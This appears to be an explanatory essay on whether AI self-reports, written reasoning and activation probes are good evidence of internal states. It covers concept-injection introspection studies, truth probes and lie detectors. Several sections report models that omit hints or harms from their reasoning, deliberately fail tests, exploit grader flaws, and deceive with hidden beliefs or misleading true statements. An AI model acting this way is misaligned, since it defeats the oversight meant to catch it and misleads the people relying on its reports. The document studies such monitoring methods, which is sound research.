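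How much a failed test counts depends mainly on the detection rate. The likelihood ratio for a failure is

(1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a brain test detects 38% of patients who can follow commands and gives no false alarms. A negative result is then 0.62 times as likely in a patient who can follow commands as in one who can't. After a negative result, a doctor who thought it 50% likely that the patient could follow commands should lower that to 38%, which is hardly enough to base a decision on. If the test detected 95% of cases and gave false alarms in 5% of patients who can't follow commands, a negative result would be good evidence that the patient can't, lowering the probability from 50% to 5%.

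Repeating a weak test can help if the reasons for failing are independent. Five failures on the test that detects the state 38% of the time would then lower the probability that the state is present from 50% to 8%. But a deaf patient will fail every test with spoken instructions, so the last four failures add no information. It is better to use tests that make different demands, with a stricter rule for a positive result so that the extra tests don't produce more false alarms.

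An experimenter can also check the test's other demands separately. If a model answers easy questions in a certain format and fails only the hard ones, the format probably isn't the cause. Engineers can sometimes also teach a copy of the model the missing skill and see whether the test detects it. This gives them a close match to the subject that is known to have the skill, which doctors rarely have. It doesn't rule out that the original model failed deliberately, because the copy may have no reason to hide the skill.

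No one knows the detection rate for experiences such as pain, because there is no group of patients known to be in pain but unable to show it. Failing to imagine tennis is almost no evidence that a patient feels nothing, since a person can be in pain but unable to concentrate for several minutes. Hawkins therefore advises doctors to consider pain relief for every patient with a disorder of consciousness, and to weigh the risk that the drugs will make the patient less alert.

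## Are a system's reports about itself good evidence?

Doctors usually find out whether patients are in pain by asking them. The answer is behaviour, like a wince, and it is good evidence of pain only if the pain helps to cause it. A report can be true without being good evidence, just as a fuel gauge stuck at "full" is right whenever the tank is full, but a driver can learn nothing from it. Similarly, a chatbot that describes itself as a language model is right, but it probably says so because its trainers taught it to, not because it has examined itself. It could also talk about feelings just because it learned from text in which people describe theirs.

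The best way to find out whether a report depends on a state is to change only that state and see whether the report changes. Psychologists have done this by varying influences on people's judgements, and AI researchers can do it by changing a model's activations.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their own judgements. *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* describes one of their experiments, in which shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings for what they thought was a consumer survey. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by about four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had affected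 their choice when the experimenters suggested it.

Nisbett and Wilson thought the shoppers had picked a plausible reason based on a theory of what makes people like stockings. A bystander could have given the same reason, so the shoppers' answers were poor evidence of what had influenced them.

There are other ways to read this experiment. *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that position may have made a pair look brighter. A woman who said she chose it for its brightness would then be wrong about the stockings but right about her reason. Another shopper might have thought she was being asked to justify her choice, not to explain how she made it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the experiment as evidence against introspection misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal.

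A second experiment is harder to explain away. In *The Halo Effect* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two interviews with the same college instructor, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said that disliking him had not affected these ratings, and that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him. The researchers could tell that these students had reversed cause and effect because the experiment itself had varied his manner.

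These results are much stronger evidence against people's reports of why they do things than against their reports of what they feel. A man may be wrong about why he snapped at his wife and still be right that his tooth hurts. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person "knows what his current sensations are".

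### Does written reasoning produce the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), from the Canadian AI institute Amii, describes a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues tested whether this text reflects what produced the answer. They asked a model the same question with and without a hint, looked for cases in which the hint changed the answer, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

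A test like this needs a correction for chance, because a model may change its answer when asked the same question again. Suppose 30% of answers switch to the hinted option, but 5% would have switched to it without the hint. Then one switch in six has nothing to do with the hint, and an explanation that omits the hint is accurate in those cases. That is far too few to explain omission rates of 61% and 75%.

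Lanham and colleagues had tried another test in 2023. They deleted part of a model's written reasoning, or inserted a mistake, and let the model continue to an answer. Accuracy fell sharply on hard questions but hardly changed on easy ones, even when they removed all the reasoning. The models evidently needed the text for hard questions but often not for easy ones. The two results are compatible because a model's answer can depend both on what it has written and on something it has not.

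Amii concludes that nobody should use written reasoning to ensure safety. This is good advice when the reasoning mentions no harm, because models that attacked outsiders in Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments often left the harm out of their reasoning. But if a model writes out a plan to attack, its developers still have good reason to stop it. Amii also claims that people, unlike models, usually say what they are thinking when they think aloud. That may be true, but Nisbett and Wilson's results show that it is not a safe assumption when people explain their choices afterwards.

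### Adding a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made the most direct test of whether a model's reports depend on its internal state. To find activations that represent bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The result is a list of numbers, v, which Lindsey added to the model's activations, h, at one layer while it answered a different question:

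h → h + αv

Here α is the strength of the injection. The model was told that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models in the study, noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, the models never reported one. A false-alarm rate of 3% would still produce no false alarms in 100 trials about 5% of the time, so a cautious estimate of the likelihood ratio for a correct report is 20/3, or about 7. A failure to report has a ratio of about 0.8, so it is almost no evidence that nothing was injected. In one trial, a model with "ocean" injected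 denied detecting anything but mentioned the ocean in the same response.

One simple explanation is that injections make a model say yes to everything. Lindsey tested Opus 4.1 with unrelated questions and found no such effect, but it does occur in smaller models. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B about injected thoughts and about unrelated matters, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Injections pushed it towards "yes" equally on both kinds of question, which fully explained its apparent success at detecting injected thoughts.

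### Detecting an injection or something odd

A model may instead detect that something is unusual, whether the cause is an injection or a strange prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials in which they left the activations alone but put odd lines in the prompt, such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi." Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B seldom reported an injection in ordinary trials and reported some of the real ones, much as Claude had. But they also reported injections when only the prompt was odd.

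That result alone would be an unfair measure of the models, because they could answer only "injection" or "nothing". Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Even with this option, none of the models could reliably distinguish an altered prompt from altered activations. Llama mostly chose "injection" and Gemma mostly chose "nothing".

This control weakens the case for introspection in these models. It is weaker evidence about Claude, which the researchers could not test in this way. They also concede that some prompts probably produce almost the same activations as an injection, and no system could distinguish the two by examining its activations.

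Other researchers have removed the odd prompt by keeping the text fixed. Zou, Sun and colleagues (*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, 2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or nowhere, and asked the model which word they had altered. Three models averaged between 44% and 66% correct on the injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. They had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so these rates are higher than they would be for concepts in general. Random injections of the same size did not produce this result, but Ferrara (*Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, 2026) points out that two injections of equal size may disrupt a model to very different degrees.

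Locating an injection may also be easier than it sounds. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences and trained a simple probe to find it from the model's activations after the last word:

| Stage of training, OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

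Even with random weights, before training, the probe was right 37% of the time. The injections were four times as large as the activations they altered, and they left a trace that was easy to read. A model that can report such a trace may still be unable to report how it solved an ordinary problem.

Models can also confuse an injected concept with something they see. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, injected concepts into models that accept pictures. These are the results for Gemma-3-27B, the only one of the six that did well:

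| Condition | Reported an injected thought | Named it correctly, without claiming to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection, blank grey picture | 44.7% | 34.7% |
| Injection, picture of an unrelated object | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| No injection | 0.3% | – |

When the researchers doubled the injection strength with the grey picture, the model reported seeing the absent object 51% of the time. When they reworded the prompt, it reported injected thoughts for 93% of pictures shown without any injection. For example, it reported the thought "temptation" when shown a picture of an apple.

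### Knowing that, but not what

A model may detect that a concept was injected without identifying which one. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts and two large models with public weights. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. The wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant concepts, whatever the researchers had injected. If the model had partly recognised the injected concept, we would expect more near misses, such as "toast" for "bread".

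Lederman and Mahowald think correct answers arise because injecting "bread" makes the model more likely to say "bread", not because the model has recognised the concept. The model had acknowledged its instructions with "Ok", and to test their explanation they replaced that reply with the concept itself. Correct naming rose by up to 18 percentage points, while detection rose by at most 11. They compare the model to Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, in that it has a real signal that something has happened but invents an account of what it was.

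Gemma-3-27B may be an exception. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked it two different questions under the same injection. It named the injected concept exactly in 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but in 3.3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. If the injection had merely made the model more likely to say the word, the two rates should have been closer.

Qwen's yes-or-no answers are also not completely reliable. At one injection layer and strength, it said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it said yes to either of these questions, so a bias towards "yes" explains some of those reports but not all.

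In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma-3-27B produces its reports. Certain components, which they call gates, favour the answer "no" by default. Injecting a concept activates many components in earlier layers, and these suppress the gates. The components activated differ between concepts. When they returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied mostly on other components in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detection from naming.

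A model's reports also depend on how readily it says "yes" or "no" in general. Before its later training, Gemma reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. In a similar model, false alarms disappeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. After that training, models may say "no" too readily. When Macar and colleagues added a single trained vector to Gemma's activations, its detection of new concepts rose by 75 percentage points without any false alarms. Gemma therefore had the information in many of the cases where it had earlier denied an injection.

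### When does a report count as introspection?

Singh and colleagues argue that a model introspects only if it has privileged access, meaning that its report uses information about its internal state that an outsider could not get from the input. They require the mutual information I(t; y) between the text t and the correct report y to be low, and the mutual information I(h(t); y) between the activations h(t) that the text produces and y to be high.

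A model can sometimes appear to report its internal states when it could be judging only the text it was given. Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama models sentences about good and bad conduct, with labels calculated from the models' own activations, and asked them to label new sentences. The models did well, but the labels largely matched whether the conduct was wrong, so judging the conduct was enough. Singh and colleagues broke this connection by shuffling the right-or-wrong labels before choosing which pattern of activations to track. Accuracy then fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label. In another version of the task, a classifier that saw only the initial encoding of the words did about as well as the models.

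The shuffled task is hard because a model has to discover an arbitrary pattern in its activations from a list of examples, so failing it is weak evidence that the model cannot introspect. But the control removes most of the original evidence for introspection.

The definition also needs a qualification. When nobody intervenes, the text and the weights determine every activation, so an outsider with a copy of the model could work out the label by running it. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a self-report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

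Singh and colleagues also claim that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Everything a language model does is a computation on its activations, so reporting a fact about them need not involve any special self-monitoring. They want evidence of a second-order process, which takes another of the system's computations as its input and can fail separately from it. For example, two students may get the same number of answers right while only one can tell which answers are likely to be wrong. Singh and colleagues think behaviour alone can never establish that a system has such a process, because that is a claim about mechanism.

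Several weaker definitions are available:

- On a "thin" definition, a report is introspective if it is accurate and the state it describes helps to cause it. Lindsey's successful trials qualify.
- Lindsey also requires that the influence does not pass through the model's own words, and that the model represents the fact that it has the state instead of just blurting out its content. The trials meet the first condition but give only indirect evidence for the second.
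- Zou and colleagues accept Lindsey's conditions and argue that detecting an anomaly can satisfy them, so it is not a rival to introspection.
- Some philosophers think people know their own minds largely by the kind of inference they use on others.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) gives an example that fits the last view. In a text game, a model has to name what is in a box, and can first give up half a point to ask a teammate. If the model was out of the room when someone might have changed the contents, it should ask. Models that had to choose immediately did no better than chance, even when they could track what a teammate knew as well as people did. When they could write out their reasoning first, several recent models matched the human players. They could have worked out what they knew by going back over the story, as they would for any other character,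 without access to their own activations.

As the strong definition implies, detecting an injection does not show a general ability to monitor one's own thinking. But an activity monitor, the program that displays how busy a computer's processor is, arguably meets that definition. It is a separate process that takes the computer's other processes as its input, and it can fail while they keep running. Nobody thinks the computer is self-aware, but the display is excellent evidence of what the processor is doing. Whether to believe a report depends more on how often such reports are right, and about which states, than on whether they count as "introspection".

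### Training models to describe themselves

Researchers can also train a model to report on itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of a language model, each to behave in a known way, such as introducing errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained one adapter, a small set of additional weights, that made each version describe its own behaviour, and attached it to models with behaviours not included in the adapter's training.

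Their main test used 56 models with hidden behaviours, all trained not to confess. Given ten guesses per model, a program that investigated them with the adapter's help found the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly at least once, but an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell which description is correct, so this result is less useful than it sounds.

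The adapter's main weakness is false alarms, as it tended to describe behaviours from its training even in models without them. For two models that failed tests on purpose, 33.0% of the adapter's responses described such behaviour, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not fail on purpose. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, so one such response would raise the probability that a model is failing on purpose from 50% to 68%. Even this weak evidence is useful, because ten other methods had failed to identify these two models reliably.

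Another model had been trained to exploit the flaws in an automatic grader. The adapter brought out 16 of its 52 implanted habits, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never brought out the aim behind them, which was to get high scores.

bigsnarfdude (2026) argues in *LLM Brain Probes vs LLM Behavioural Language* that the adapter can be seen as a probe that answers in sentences, but prefers ordinary probes because developers train a model's language directly and could train it to conceal things. This concern is reasonable, but training can change activations too. Braun and colleagues made a decoder fail by changing a network's activations while keeping its answers the same.

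Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter draws out knowledge the model already has. In a smaller model, a minimal adapter at a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance, so the minimal adapter can't have needed to learn much. But a simple probe can extract information that a model never uses, and the researchers do not claim to have shown introspection in the strict sense. "Readout" seems the safer description, since the connection between the behaviour and the words came from training on labelled examples. Rubin and colleagues cite a finding by Tang and colleagues that accurate reports of an internal signal can rely on other signals that usually accompany it, and that training with deliberate interventions reduces this reliance.

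A readout can still be better evidence than a spontaneous report, because researchers can measure its errors on models whose behaviour they already know. They could test whether the model contributes any privileged knowledge by training a second model to describe the first from its ordinary answers alone. If the second model did as well with the same resources, an auditor would have no reason to prefer the first model's description of itself.

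## Does looking inside settle the question?

Researchers who don't trust a model's reports about itself can train a probe to read its activations. To train one for truth, they collect statements that are clearly true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country." They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last word, where the model can draw on everything before it. The simplest kind of probe then calculates

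p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w·h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The model stays the same, and the probe never sees the words. The researchers then test the probe on new statements.

If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information that correlates with truth, but the model may not use it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster does very well by reversing whatever the uncle says. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them, and he invests according to his own opinions.

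The information may also come straight from the wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares a probe's score with a floor, which is how well a simple program does from the text alone, and a ceiling, which is the best possible score from the full input:

share of headroom = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one study, a probe on a Llama-2 model explained 36% of the variation in the locations of places in New York City. A program that used only the spelling of the places' names explained 33%, so the probe gave little evidence of a map inside the model. For places around the world, the program explained 61% and the probe explained 91%, closing 77% of the gap between the program's score and 100%.

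### Four criteria for a belief

The same two philosophers later proposed what else a representation needs before it counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give four criteria, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects the model should know about.
- **Coherence:** they fit together logically, and rewording a statement doesn't change them.
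- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding them works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on them, as an agent relies on its beliefs, in deciding what to output.

Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model does well. But researchers can label only uncontroversial statements, and among those, "true" largely coincides with "widely believed" and "easy to check online", so a probe could learn any of the three. Coherence doesn't require labels, but a probe can be coherent without tracking truth. The probabilities that a statement is true and that it is false add up to 1, but so do the probabilities that it is both true and widely believed and that it is not both.

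Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because a representation that needed a new probe for every subject would be of little use to researchers. Failing this requirement is therefore weak evidence that a model has no beliefs, since the model might represent truth differently for each subject.

Use is the hardest criterion to test because nobody knows in general how a model turns beliefs into text. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would say different things. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If researchers shifted its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then chose the newspaper, they would have some evidence that it used the representation as a belief.

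### The trouble with "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on affirmative statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, with impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." The ranges cover probes at three layers:

| Subject | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on some negations |
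|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Some of these scores are well below the 50% that guessing would give. Suppose a probe is right 82% of the time on affirmative statements and 37% of the time on negated ones, and within each group is equally accurate on true and false statements. For an affirmative statement, a reading of "true" has a likelihood ratio of 4.6. For a negated statement the ratio is 0.6, so the same reading is evidence that the statement is false, and someone who didn't know this would wrongly become more confident that it was true.

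Collin Burns and colleagues tried to train probes without labels. They trained each probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, and rewarded it when the two readings added up to 1 and one of them was close to 0. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that a probe can meet both conditions perfectly just by detecting the word "not". When they tried the method, the average reading at the last layer was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, and the probe was right only 55% of the time. This happened despite a step meant to hide which statement was negated.

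Later work explains part of the failure. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, found that models represent truth along two directions, one general and one that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. With invented numbers, the problem looks like this:

| Statement | General signal | Signal that reverses under negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | +1 | +2 | +3 |
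| False, affirmative | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| True, negated | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| False, negated | −1 | +2 | +1 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can fit its training data without separating the two signals. If it adds them up, it will be wrong about every negated statement. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can learn to rely on the general signal. Bürger and colleagues' classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate at detecting more complex lies.

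The choice of layer also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on affirmative statements gave reversed readings for negated ones in layers 4 to 10 but generalised well in the middle layers. The use of early layers can't be the whole explanation for probe failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed near the end of the network.

The best evidence that probes find more than wording comes from testing them on subjects they weren't trained on. Garg reanalysed probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on translations from Spanish. The probes classified 97% of the translations correctly, while a program trained on the wording of the same comparisons classified 49% correctly. Probes trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities classified about 96 to 99% of negated translations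 correctly, and wording again didn't help. Probes trained only on affirmative statements about cities did much worse on the negated versions, classifying about 75% correctly in a model with 13 billion weights and 37% in one with 70 billion.

It is therefore no longer plausible that probes for truth cannot handle negation, but whether they find beliefs is still disputed. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that shifting the model's representation of a premise along a probe's direction also shifted the probe's reading for the conclusion, which suggests that the model uses this direction when it draws inferences. But adding context irrelevant to a statement's truth often changed the reading too.

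The signal may also track something close to truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) used a very small model to show how such a signal can arise. In their training data, true statements tended to appear with other true ones, so telling true from false helped the model predict what came next. A signal learned this way could reflect how reliable a passage is as well as whether a particular sentence is true.

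### The Othello board

The case for an internal representation is stronger in the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs and flip the opponent's discs that they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

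These probes were small neural networks, so they might have computed the board themselves from a record of the moves. In Garg's tests, a simple program that recorded who had placed each disc, but never calculated which discs had flipped, got 80% of squares right. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, got 74%, so its score was no evidence that the model kept track of flips.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, asked instead whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. With this coding, Garg's linear probe was right 99% of the time and the simple program 81%. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so a weighted sum can't convert one coding into the other. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that a model's variables may not be the ones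 researchers expect.

Interventions showed that the model used this information. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe decoded a board with one square altered, and the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations, much as Lindsey injected concepts. If the model had not used the information the probe decoded, these changes would not have led it to predict the right new moves.

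The interventions show that the model uses a representation of the board to predict moves, but not that it will use that representation for everything a person would. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) suggests that the model may rely on simpler patterns late in a game, when few moves remain. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that models that almost always made legal moves did not use the state of the board when researchers trained them on new tasks.

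The Othello experiments, like the interchange interventions that located answers in attention heads, had a clear standard of success, because the rules of the game determine which moves are legal on the altered board. No such rules determine how a model should behave when a belief is altered. Marks and Tegmark altered a model's representations of truth, which changed its judgements of whether statements were true. This is good evidence that the model uses those representations in this one task, but a belief should also affect choices like the one about the umbrella.

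### Belief or acceptance?

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that even a representation that met all four criteria might not be a belief. It might instead be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, treating a claim as good enough to act on whether or not one believes it. For example, an electrician who thinks a cable is probably dead will still treat it as live. Like beliefs, acceptances guide action, cover many subjects and have to be reasonably consistent, so researchers using a probe could easily mistake them for beliefs.

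A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change, whereas what someone accepts depends on the stakes. If the electrician only had to label the cable on a diagram, he might call it dead. To tell belief from acceptance, an observer has to vary the evidence and the stakes separately. Friedman and Duede think that probes trained on "true" and "false" labels are too coarse for this, and that even designing a suitable set of examples would be a research project.

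They are right about ordinary probes, but watching what the electrician does isn't enough either. His actions would change with the stakes even if his belief stayed the same, because a 5% chance that the cable is live matters more when the shock could kill him. Researchers could combine the two methods by changing the stakes in a model's instructions and reading the probe each time. If the model acted more cautiously while the reading stayed the same, the reading would look more like a belief, whereas a reading that moved with the stakes would look more like an acceptance.

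### Feathers, fish and conversations

Friedman and Duede take their approach from a 2017 neuroscience paper by John Krakauer and colleagues, who argued that researchers cannot understand the brain's circuits without first studying behaviour. Similarly, nobody would discover flight by examining an ostrich feather in isolation. A biologist first has to notice that birds fly by flapping their wings, and can then ask how feathers help.

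Their more detailed example is a fish that finds objects in the dark with a weak electric field. When two of these fish meet, each alters its signal to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that signals this broad occur mainly in communication between fish, while prey produce narrow signals that reach only part of the body. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

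For language models, Friedman and Duede propose "ecologically sensitive behavioral analysis", which treats a conversation as the model's environment. Researchers would vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools available, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can use, then observe what the model writes and which tools it uses.

They also recommend severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. Suppose 80% of models with some ability pass a test, and 1% of those without it do. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 80. A probe that scores well on statements like those it was trained on has not passed a severe test, because a probe that detects whether a statement is widely believed would score just as well.

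One of Friedman and Duede's examples is a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues. The researchers asked models for their views on topics such as banning single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as which kind of utensils to use. After the models read about the topic or debated it, both their stated views and their choices had shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that this is useful to know even if the models have no beliefs.

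They accept that such findings may not apply in other contexts, and see the slow progress as appropriate caution. This is reasonable, but the method can still fail on models that behave differently when tested, because an evaluator who doesn't know which cue a model responds to may never vary it.

### What internal access can make up for

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take a more favourable view of looking inside. They concede that there is much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but add that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". Herrmann and Levinstein explain why the usual methods of inferring beliefs from choices fall short for models. An economist can ask a woman to choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, and learn which she thinks is more likely. A model can't collect the dollar and may not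 want it. But researchers can read and change any activation, and restart the model with no memory of earlier questions.

The first half of this argument is weaker than it was in 2024. Models now carry out long tasks with tools, so they produce far more behaviour, and Smolin and Wilder recovered fairly consistent degrees of belief from models' answers alone. Access is also perfect only in that researchers can see every number; they still have to work out what the numbers mean, and outside evaluators often can't see them.

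Internal evidence is most useful when something may prevent a state from showing in behaviour, as with brain scans of unresponsive patients. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Probes classified negated statements as true or false with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every model, but several models made little use of this information in their answers until after that training. Someone who saw only the earlier answers would have concluded that those models could not represent the truth of negated statements.

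The later training could also make answers worse. Laubrock asked the models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers often ranked them the wrong way round. On average, the later training made the answers less sensitive to the difference.

Behaviour is more useful for deciding what kind of state researchers have found and when it matters. Laubrock's probes show that information about truth was present, but can't show whether it was a belief or an acceptance, or whether it would affect a decision outside the experiment. In Othello, researchers could establish what the model represented and how it used that information, because they knew the correct board for every list of moves and the correct response to every change.

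### Breaking the circle

Internal and behavioural evidence depend partly on each other. To train a probe for lies, researchers need examples of lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. This definition treats what the model says in another setting as what it "really" believes. A researcher who later uses the probe to overrule the model's answers is therefore relying on one piece of behaviour to correct another.

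People faced a similar problem with thermometers. They first had to check them in cases where nobody doubted the result, such as freezing or boiling water. Once the thermometers had proved reliable there, people could trust them over their own sense of what felt warm. Researchers can calibrate a probe in much the same way:

1. They collect cases in which several independent signs agree about the state.
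2. They train the probe on some of these cases and then leave it unchanged.
3. They test it on known cases of a different kind.
4. Where the probe and the model's behaviour disagree, they predict some further behaviour that played no part in the training, and check whether it occurs.

Suppose a model outputs the statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but the probe classifies the statement as false. If the probe is right, the model should answer "Canberra" once it has no reason to lie, and should choose Canberra when planning a visit to the Australian parliament. Shifting the representation towards "true" should make the model choose Sydney more often. If none of this happens, the researcher should doubt the probe. This test is not circular, because it uses different behaviour from the behaviour that supplied the labels.

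Calibration can fail when the new cases differ from the known ones in relevant ways. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, including two probes. When instructions or circumstances in the prompt led models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But both probes, and a detector based on the model's word probabilities, were much less accurate on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said.

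Only a program that read the models' written reasoning still did well, averaging 82% across lies and honest replies. Cooney warns that this was partly an artefact, because the researchers had verified the hidden beliefs by reading the same kind of reasoning. A model whose reasoning concealed its belief would probably have failed that check, so the program's score is weak evidence of how it would do on such a model.

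A probe may also measure the wrong thing. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceived people with misleading statements that were not false. For example, a salesman who says that a car "passed its last inspection" may be hiding that the inspection was nine years ago. A probe calibrated on falsehoods may miss this kind of deception because the statement is true.

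A probe that works on one genre of text can fail on another. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training, the model got better at judging whether a human or an AI had written newspaper and textbook passages. On chat messages, however, its answers now ranked human and AI texts the wrong way round, as did a probe trained on news. Laubrock could discover this because the true author of every message was known. Researchers have no cases in any AI system where they know whether pain is present, so they cannot calibrate a pain probe this way.
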